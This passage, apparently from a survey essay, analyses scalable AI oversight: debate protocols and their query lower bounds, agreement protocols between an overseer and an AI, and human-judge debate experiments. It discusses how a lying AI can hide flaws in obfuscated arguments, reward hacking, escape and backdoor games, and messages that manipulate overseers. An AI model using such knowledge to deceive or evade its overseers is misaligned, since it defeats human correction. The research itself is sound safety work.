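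These figures assume that an honest Alice answers every sub-claim correctly. If she makes an honest mistake in one in a thousand of the final answers that Bob reaches, she loses about as often as a liar whom the protocol catches one time in 1,024, so the overseer could not reliably tell them apart. Deeper debates and higher limits require her to be even more accurate. The protocol also assumes that people can easily tell whether the sub-claims settle the claim above them, and the count of one judgement per debate excludes any human work to check this.

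### Honest arguments that lose

The limit on ρ makes the protocol safe by stopping Alice from hiding a factor of x. Her argument requires every range to be free of factors, so if she splits the numbers into 99 ranges, ρ is 99 and she loses at once. But the limit also restricts what the protocol can confirm. An ordinary mathematical proof is correct only if every step is correct, so an honest Alice who has only such a proof also loses.

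Barnes raised this objection to prover-estimator debate in 2025. She thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples in which she first described the problem. A judge could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest ones among them. Her objection also applies to the protocol based on fractional block sensitivity, because it covers the same stable arguments.

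How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for conclusions based on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in the empirical sciences. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell that it is independent.

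### Whose queries does the lower bound count?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the factor ρ^d is unavoidable. If all leaf questions in a tree are different and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε < 1/2 needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to human judgement. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error of 5 per cent, that is at least 922 queries, about 30 per cent of the 3,070 judgements above.

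The proof starts from human answers that make Alice's claim true and changes a few of them to make it false. At the top of the tree, the weights from the dual program are used to draw a random sensitive set that contains each sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ. Repeating this step below every sub-claim in the set eventually gives a set of leaves. Changing the human's answers at those leaves flips the top claim, but each leaf is in the set with probability at most ρ^-d. A checker that asks m questions therefore hits the set with probability at most mρ^-d. If it misses the set and Alice behaves as if nothing had changed, the checker sees the same things as before.

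This theorem treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts their queries together. It assumes that Bob is honest and sees the full tree. If Bob predicts for himself what a human would say about a leaf, that counts as a query, but Alice's queries don't count.

The theorem's lower bound applies to the combined effort of Bob and the human in finding a flaw, however they divide it, so it does not prove that a human has to answer 922 questions. In doubly-efficient debate on the same tree, a human answers only one question, but Alice has to write out billions of steps and Bob may have to check them all. Bob can also reduce the human's work in the new protocol if he can predict the human's answers. He plays all 3,070 debates, predicts the human's verdict on each, and asks the human to judge only one that he expects Alice to lose.

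### Opening the black box

Everyone in these protocols has only black-box access to human judgement, so they can ask questions but can't use any description of how a person reaches an answer. No black-box protocol can beat ρ^d on such a tree by more than a constant factor. Li and his co-authors therefore conclude in their introduction that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption.

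The proof of IP = PSPACE shows how much an overseer can achieve with a formula, which can be evaluated at points where no yes-or-no question exists. To do the same with human judgement, the overseer would have to "read the code" behind it, which Li and his co-authors consider implausible. A weaker assumption might be enough. For example, Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree oracles needs only one query.

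The closing discussion in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is less definite than the introduction and mentions exploiting Alice's limited computing power as another possibility. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, however hard it is to compute, including one that perfectly imitates an honest AI with a true claim. A real AI might not be able to compute such an imitation.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way for Bob to exploit such limits. He secretly plants a solution in a problem of the same kind as Alice's sub-claims, then challenges her to solve it. For example, if she claims that a range contains no factor of x, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her to factor the product. If she fails, the judge has no reason to believe that she would have noticed a factor of x. The essay reports that this works for some classes of problems but not others.

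## How many bits does agreement take when nobody lies?

Proofs and debates have to guard against lies, but an overseer and an AI can disagree even when both are sincere, as Yao assumed his two players were. They may have seen different evidence or started with different expectations.

Aumann proved in 1976 that such a disagreement cannot last under certain conditions. Both parties must be Bayesians, who hold a probability for every possible state of the world and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. They must also share a prior, meaning they would have agreed on the probability of every state before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates are then common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Neither party needs to know what evidence the other has.

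The theorem does not limit how long the two sides must talk before they agree. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that the length of the conversation need not depend on how much each side knows. Aaronson writes that he had expected the conversation to be very long, which would have helped explain why honest people so often disagree.

### An exchange of estimates

Suppose a company leaked data in one of the twelve months of last year, each equally likely. Its alarm was off in April and May, and the overseer and the AI want to know how likely it is that the leak happened then. The AI's logs show only whether the leak was in January–April, May–August or September–December. The overseer's records distinguish only January–May, June–October and November–December. Each knows how the other's records divide the year. The leak was in fact in February. They take turns stating a probability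 and nothing else:

| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | The leak was before September, or the AI would have said 0% |
| Overseer | 40% | The leak was before June, or the overseer would have said 0% |
| AI | 25% | The leak was not in May, or the AI would have said 100% |
| Overseer | 25% | Nothing new |

The overseer changes their mind when the AI gives the same number a second time. If the AI's logs had pointed to May–August, the AI would have learned from the overseer's 40 per cent that the month was May.

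Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this procedure always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. Aaronson proved that the two estimates are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 10 per cent, that is at most 1,000 messages, however much evidence there is.

The proof tracks the mean square of the latest estimate over all the states that the prior allows. A listener's new estimate combines the speaker's estimate with the listener's own evidence, so its mean square is higher by exactly the mean square of the gap between the two estimates. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square can't exceed 1, and the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages. In the example, the mean square rises from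 0.042 to 0.067 and then to 0.104.

An exact estimate can take any number of bits to write down, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. Both parties work out what an outsider who had heard only their messages would estimate. Each then says only whether its own estimate is well above that figure, well below it or close to it. His proof allows up to 3,072/(δε²) messages, which for ε = δ = 10 per cent is about 6 million bits. Two parties with a million bits of evidence each could share all of it in 2 million bits. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant, but as it stands, his method is guaranteed to save communication only when there is a great deal of evidence.

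Stating estimates is not always the fastest way to agree. In one of Aaronson's examples, stating them takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while two short messages with deliberately added noise are enough.

### Many objectives, many agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended this setting to N agents, a mix of people and AIs, who must agree on M objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state between 0 and 1. The agents may start from different priors. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. According to the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), there are objectives and priors for which every protocol needs on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

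The logarithm comes from Aaronson's argument about one objective and one pair. The AI holds a number x and the overseer a number y, both random between 0 and 1, and they want to agree on the average, (x + y)/2. Suppose the AI sends t bits. For a given y, the overseer can have at most 2^t different estimates, one for each message. The AI's estimate is within ε of the overseer's only if x lies in a particular interval of length 4ε. The 2^t intervals cover at most a fraction 4ε·2^t of the possible values of x, and this fraction must be at least 1 − δ. So t must be at least log((1 − δ)/ε) − 2. With ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the AI must send at least five bits, and by the same argument the overseer must too.

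For M = 1,000 objectives, N = 2 agents and ε = 1 per cent, N² is 4 and log(1/ε) is 6.64, so Nayebi's bound is about 26,600 bits, up to a constant factor. That is a little more than a page of plain text. If half of the bits are a person's answers to yes-or-no questions, and each answer takes ten seconds, the person needs about 37 hours, which is substantial but manageable. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", which follows only if M is astronomically large, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective.

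### What the bound takes for granted

The number of bits grows in proportion to M in a way that depends on the objectives having nothing in common. In Nayebi's proof, each objective has its own separate inputs, so nothing the agents learn about one helps with another. Suppose the 1,000 objectives are different weighted averages of the same twenty numbers, of which the AI knows ten and the overseer the other ten. If each side sends its ten numbers using seven bits for each, all 1,000 pairs of estimates match to within 1 per cent after a total of 140 bits. Nayebi's examples of objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. A person's views on one of these surely help to predict their views on the others, though nobody knows how much that would reduce the number of bits.

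The factor N² comes from adding up the bits exchanged by all pairs of agents, as if every pair had to talk separately, which isn't necessary when the objective is an average. If 100 agents each hold one number, 99 of them can send their numbers to the last, which works out the average and sends it back to each of them. With nine bits per message, everyone agrees to within 1 per cent after 1,782 bits. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles this total, whereas a total proportional to N² would quadruple. Often the AIs need to agree only with the people they work for, not with one another.

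Nayebi proves a much larger lower bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which the agents first build a common prior. Let D be the number of states that matter for an objective, and let ν measure the distance between the agents' priors. If each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, the agents need on the order of M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, Dν is then about 105,000, while the base-2 logarithm is only 6.64.

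Nayebi argues that the limit on each bit's effect is realistic because people and machines usually revise their beliefs gradually. But the limit excludes plain statements of fact, because a message that rules out a state changes its relative likelihood by more than any constant factor. If the AI and the overseer know all twenty facts between them, they can exchange what they know in at most 40 bits. Both then know the state, and their priors no longer matter.

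### Upper bounds and limited computing power

In Nayebi's model, agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement. They need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term covers the search for a common prior, and the second covers the exchange of estimates that follows. For two agents with 1,000 objectives, ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the second term alone is about 5 × 10^17, while the lower bound is 26,600 bits. Nayebi describes the bounds as tight "up to polynomial terms", which in this example amount to a factor of about 19 trillion.

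Part of this gap arises because Nayebi's calculation has Aaronson's bound for N agents growing with 1/δ², while Aaronson gives 1/δ. With that correction, the same argument yields M²N⁵/(δε²), or about 6 × 10^12 messages.

Real agents can't revise probabilities for a million states exactly. In Aaronson's protocol for agents with limited computing power, the agents estimate each other's expectations by sampling and add a little random noise to their messages. Without the noise, a tiny sampling error could change a message from "close" to "well above" and mislead the listener. The number of messages stays on the order of 1/(δε²). The computing time doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), so Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

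Nayebi extends this protocol to many objectives and different priors, which makes the time exponential in D as well. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, the formula gives about 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which must also make the conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that agreement itself takes that many steps. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignore their evidence and both say 1/2 agree before exchanging any messages.

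Nayebi also has a lower bound for protocols based on sampling. If two priors differ by ν, the agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send anything, and ν can be as small as e^-D. A difference that small barely changes an estimate unless the agents are estimating what happens in a situation nearly as rare, so the bound matters much more for rare disasters than for average behaviour. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, where an AI exploits flaws in the measure of its success, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

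The paper recommends settling on a few objectives that people can agree on. Nayebi proposes corrigibility as such a set, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. The paper also recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of covering all situations evenly, and using conversations of several turns that exploit the structure of a task. None of this advice depends on the exact growth in M or N, since nobody can test an AI in every situation.

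### Agreeing on a poor answer

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a two-bit example in which agreement doesn't help. Alice and Bob each hold one random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Each puts the probability at 50 per cent, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates, even though they would know the answer if they shared their bits.

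The loss can be much greater. In an example based on *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), two agents each receive a random whole number from 0 to 1,023. They have to name the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 1,024, and a correct answer of 0 earns slightly more than any other correct answer. Each agent knows only its own number, so every remainder looks equally likely to it. Both therefore propose 0, and exchanging more proposals doesn't change their answer, which is right one time in 1,024. If they sent each other their numbers instead, they would use 20 bits and always be right.

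Bedaywi and colleagues also show that agents can agree early and still be many rounds away from a final answer. Suppose two agents hold whole numbers between 1 and a million that differ by at most 1, and must decide whether the numbers are equal. Except at the ends of the range, "different" is the better guess, so both say "different" round after round. Each round rules out only the outermost remaining numbers. On average, it takes at least 31,000 rounds until nothing more can change their minds, although they could settle the question with one bit each by saying whether their numbers are odd or even.

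### Agreement without a common prior

A doctor and a diagnostic model have no common prior, and neither is a perfect Bayesian. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops both requirements and assumes a form of calibration instead. The doctor and the model discuss one patient after another and learn the outcome after each discussion. For the model to be calibrated, the outcome must occur in 70 per cent of the cases in which the doctor has just said 40 per cent and the model replies 70, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. The doctor's replies must meet the same condition.

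If both the doctor and the model meet the condition, then over a long enough series of patients they agree to within ε in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound, and their final estimates are more accurate than either side's first ones. If they name the best treatment instead of a probability, 1/(εδ) rounds are enough. When ε and δ are both 10 per cent, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. An efficient algorithm can make any existing model meet the condition, but no algorithm can do that for the doctor.

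*Collaborative Prediction* adds a condition under which agreement also pools what the two sides know. Whenever some model with all the evidence could beat a constant guess, at least one side must be able to beat that guess slightly using only its own evidence. The two-bit example fails this condition because neither bit is useful without the other. Collina and colleagues also prove that, for every prior, the estimate two Bayesians agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both sides' evidence.

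Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't rely on agreement. It starts from a full table of probabilities and rewards, and assumes only that some protocol of c bits leads to good decisions, even if that protocol is hard to find. The algorithm sorts each side's possible observations into groups, chosen so that short conversations are worth almost the same when each side knows only its group. Each side then sends its group. The decisions are nearly as good as the c-bit protocol's, and the number of bits grows exponentially with c but doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, if the decisions must be perfect, no efficient algorithm can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP.

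None of these methods verifies the AI's work. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice puts it at 90. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate, once he has heard hers, to be 90 per cent on average. An overseer with no evidence of his own would adopt the AI's number, whether or not the AI had done the work properly. He can partly protect himself by checking whether the AI's past 90 per cent predictions came true nine times out of ten. But he can check only questions whose answers eventually became known, and an AI that is well calibrated on those could still be wrong about the rest.

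## How much do real judges read, and how well do they decide?

The bounds so far count bits, rounds and queries, but a human overseer has limited time. The time each bit takes depends on its content and on what the overseer has to do with it.

### From bits to minutes

Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, and eight bits a character, that is 192 bits a second. Judging is slower than reading. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), annotators spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements of arguments made by AIs. They averaged at least nine minutes on each transcript, which had no more than 900 words, so they got through at most about 100 words a minute.

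| Bits | As plain text | Time to read | Time at the judges' pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or 3 characters | 0.1 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 2,511 | about 50 words | 13 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 2^20 | about 22,000 words | 1.5 hours | 3.6 hours |

The times for the two smaller amounts are misleading. The 2,511 bits are the messages of the sum-check protocol for a million addresses, and checking them takes arithmetic with ten-digit numbers. A computer does this instantly, but a person would need more than half a minute. Twenty bits can point to one place in the company's record, but the overseer then has to find that place and read enough around it to judge it. A page takes about two minutes to read, or more than four at the judges' pace.

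The time needed for oversight therefore depends on how long each judgement takes as well as on how many are needed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people took about 11 minutes on average to decide whether one claim was true, a judgement that yields a single bit. At that rate, the 299 spot checks for a computation that tolerates 1 per cent of wrong answers would take 55 hours. The 3,070 debates needed to catch a lie in a tree of depth five, with a sensitivity limit of 4, would take fourteen 40-hour weeks. Hiring more people would finish a batch sooner, but an AI agent that needs a verdict before its next step would still wait about 11 minutes each time.

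### Six pixels out of 784

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that saw only a few pixels of a picture. Two programs looked at the whole picture, which showed a handwritten digit, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. The judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

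The network identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, where Irving and colleagues counted a win only if it beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. A pixel's position takes about ten bits and its brightness eight, so six pixels take about 108 bits.

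The result depended on making the liar commit to a digit at the start. Without that commitment, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Allowing debaters to reveal only bright pixels also helped the liar. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and the honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

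Irving and colleagues also built a game for people in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but the researchers left a proper experiment to others.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

Later experiments used natural language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

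Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5 per cent of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8 per cent. The average story had 27,700 characters, so judges in debates saw about 970 characters of it, or 7,800 bits. Including the arguments, a session came to about 1,000 words.

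Michael and colleagues also measured how much the judges learned, counting a move from 50 per cent confidence in the right answer to certainty as one bit. Each round of debate contained more than 10,000 bits of text but gave the judge only 0.09 bits on average. Confident mistakes were much of the reason the average was so low. A judge who moves from 50 to 95 per cent confidence in the right answer gains 0.93 bits, but one who moves just as far towards the wrong answer loses 3.3. A judge who always ends at 95 per cent confidence and is right 84 per cent of the time therefore gains an average of only a quarter of a bit per debate, close to what the real judges gained.

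Some judges went wrong by reading too little. In a third of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which gave the other debater no chance to reply. In 38 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side.

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 argued, because it quoted little new evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues got better results from a newer model by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Their human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with a single adviser. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate did not raise their accuracy.

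The table also includes results from Rahman and colleagues, whose 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half doubted it.

| Experiment | Judges | Two debaters | One adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
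| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 70% | 60% | 61–63% |

The single adviser is a weak baseline because it defends a wrong answer half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, it left judges slightly less accurate than before. Comparing debate with no help better shows how much judges gain from the reading time. At 11 minutes each, the 448 debates about COVID-19 took about 82 hours, and judges ended with 31 more right answers than they started with, or about one for every two and a half hours.

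### When the judge can see everything

Debate clearly helps a judge who has not read the story, and such a judge resembles an overseer with no time to read the company's record. Other overseers have all the information but can't follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases on nine tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. When the debaters had read an article that the judge lacked, debate also beat answering without help, but it did not beat letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics or logic puzzles, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly.

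Two experiments from 2026 looked more closely at judges who can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second model say whether it agreed. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. Compared with hearing only the solver, hearing the critic as well raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

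The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations without a benefit, the judges checked less themselves after reading a critique and summarised it instead. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and the rebuttals that followed made no measurable difference, so leaving them out would save reading.

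Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with collaboration. They took expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right, and told the models to find the source of their disagreement. Each could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model judging the result was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate, which is about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate in good faith. If both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it, so the protocol is not sound against an AI that lies.

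### More levels and more checks

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, timed people answering Chinese reading-comprehension questions with different amounts of help. People who answered by themselves took 17.8 minutes and were right 72 per cent of the time. Those who saw two other people's answers took 13.9 minutes and were right 79 per cent of the time. Those who also saw two critiques of these answers took 10.3 minutes and were right 84 per cent of the time.

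This makes the last person's job easier but uses the work of everyone before them. For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues took majority votes that required about the same total effort. On the reading questions, a vote among people who had compared answers also reached 84 per cent. On the other four tasks, the extra level of criticism scored between 0.2 and 4 points higher than such a vote.

When a model wrote the answers and critiques, people's accuracy stopped improving after fewer levels. On hard mathematics questions, they scored 44 per cent alone, 69 per cent when they judged the model's answers and 70 per cent when they judged its critiques of them. Adding another level lowered their score to 66 per cent. They took 21 to 25 minutes per question at every level.

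An overseer who questions one AI also has to decide how many checks to make, since fatigue makes later checks less reliable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with assumed error rates. A correctly executed check lets a false claim pass at most 20 per cent of the time. The overseer has a 98.5 per cent chance of doing the first check correctly, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. If the overseer wants to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones, 2 to 11 checks will meet both limits. A single check could let too many false claims pass, while mistakes over twelve checks could lead the overseer to reject too many true ones.

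Zhang and colleagues also show when several small checks beat a complete one. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large matrices, and the overseer could redo the whole multiplication correctly with probability 93.8 per cent. In the worst case, every slip lets a false result through, so the overseer would accept up to 6.2 per cent of false results. For the same total effort, the overseer could instead run five random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly. After allowing for slips, the chance of accepting a false result falls to 3.3 per cent, and a true result still passes at least 91 per cent of the time. The advantage depends on how demanding the full multiplication is. At half the assumed mental load, redoing the multiplication would let through at most 3.4 per cent of false results.

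Nobody has measured these reliabilities in people. Zhang and colleagues simulated the human with an AI model. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Has anyone seen the logarithm?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight depends on ability, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins ten games out of eleven. Models of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. In one of these games, debate, the judge was the overseer. Better models were better judges, while the debaters' success hardly changed with their ability, which is what an overseer would want.

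Engels and colleagues then calculated how well a chain of models could work, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next once it is trusted. For a total gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate. It succeeds 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other games, which involve finding a hidden traitor, finding a backdoor in a program and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. All these rates fall further for stronger systems.

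These scaling laws relate success to skill and don't measure how much a judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the amount a judge reads in a debate can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the input's length. Testing this would require asking the same kind of question about records of, say, a thousand, a million and a billion bits, and measuring how much a judge must read at each size to stay equally accurate. No such experiment seems to have been published. The rewinding experiment with up to 67 million views comes closest, but it tested spot checks of a robust computation, and a classifier answered the queries.

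The debates with human judges also differ from the game in the theory. Khan and colleagues note that the judge in the original proposal settles only one disputed part, while their own judges read the whole transcript. For a story of 222,000 bits in which every bit can matter, the theoretical minimum is about 18 bits. Michael and colleagues' judges saw 7,800 bits of the story and several times as much argument.

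When debaters halve a dispute in each round, only the last rounds reach something the judge can check. In the experiments, though, later rounds hardly mattered. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect, Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Elasky and colleagues saw no gain from rebuttals. This suggests that the models mostly restated their cases and seldom narrowed the dispute. The logarithmic bound could still hold for AIs that have learned to halve the dispute in each round.

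### Messages that could corrupt the overseer

Long messages take more time to read, and they also give the AI more room to mislead or manipulate the reader. This second worry shaped the discussion of iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. An overseer splits a hard question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of an AI assistant. The AI then learns to imitate the whole team, and the overseer starts again with better assistants.

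If a message could turn its reader against the task, through blackmail or a persuasive but wrong philosophical argument, one corrupted assistant could send it to the others. This is more likely in large teams. If one message in a million had this effect, a team that exchanged a million messages would have a 63 per cent chance of encountering at least one.

Ordinary persuasion is already hard to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, from November 2026, describes experiments where language models argued with people for true or false answers. Truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their first answers, and 45 per cent of those confident answers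 were wrong. An overseer who needs an AI's help will usually be unsure of the answer.

Christiano's remedy is a low-bandwidth overseer, who only receives messages from a small, fixed set. He guessed that a set of 10^8 possible messages (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and one of 10^30 (about 100 bits) probably unsafe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 two-word messages. At ten seconds each, people could test them all in about 280,000 hours, or some 150 working years. A judge who reads 23 bits in cross-examination stays within the size he guessed was probably safe, while one who reads a 900-word transcript far exceeds it.

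### What a low-bandwidth overseer cannot judge

An overseer who sees only two words at a time can't translate a paragraph, recognise a face or notice that a polite letter contains a threat. People do these things by taking in the whole, often without being able to explain how. If an overseer can receive only 10^8 possible messages, a table of replies could replace the overseer, so a team of low-bandwidth overseers can do only what a team of such tables could do. People would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning in advance, and the AI would learn those methods instead of learning to think as people do.

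Some ways of splitting a question are also dangerous. An assistant might split "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Each part looks reasonable, but an AI that works this way pursues its own approximate model of the user's values and may no longer accept correction. With narrow messages, people have to find safe ways to split questions before they start.

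Christiano expected that some of the lost abilities could be recovered. He tried a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture by making smaller and smaller claims, down to a single pixel, and concluded that the honest side could win quite easily. An AI that can't translate through two-word messages itself could also use an outside translator.

A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question and can read anything he has time for. He can use common sense, notice problems that nobody listed in advance and decide how to split the question. People could try this with existing AI systems, without first settling hard questions about values and decision-making. If a team of high-bandwidth overseers can't do a task, low-bandwidth overseers won't manage it either, so experiments with high-bandwidth teams are useful for both designs. However, a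 high-bandwidth overseer is difficult to secure. Supporters hope that other methods, such as training specifically against the worst inputs, will protect him, but nobody has shown that they would be enough for a large team.

Debate experiments give some support both to letting judges read more and to restricting what they read. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. A second AI can therefore make it safer for a judge to read more. But the same judges were most accurate with verified quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer.

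A verified quote can be long and still leave the AI little freedom. To pick a passage of up to 250 characters from one of the stories used by Michael and colleagues, a debater needs about 15 bits to specify where it starts and 8 to specify its length. The debater chooses only those 23 bits, while the judge reads up to 2,000. If the AI decides only where an overseer looks, he can therefore read whole pages without giving it much room to manipulate him. This works for company records that somebody else wrote, but not for a contract the AI drafted, because every passage the lawyer reads is then a message from the AI.
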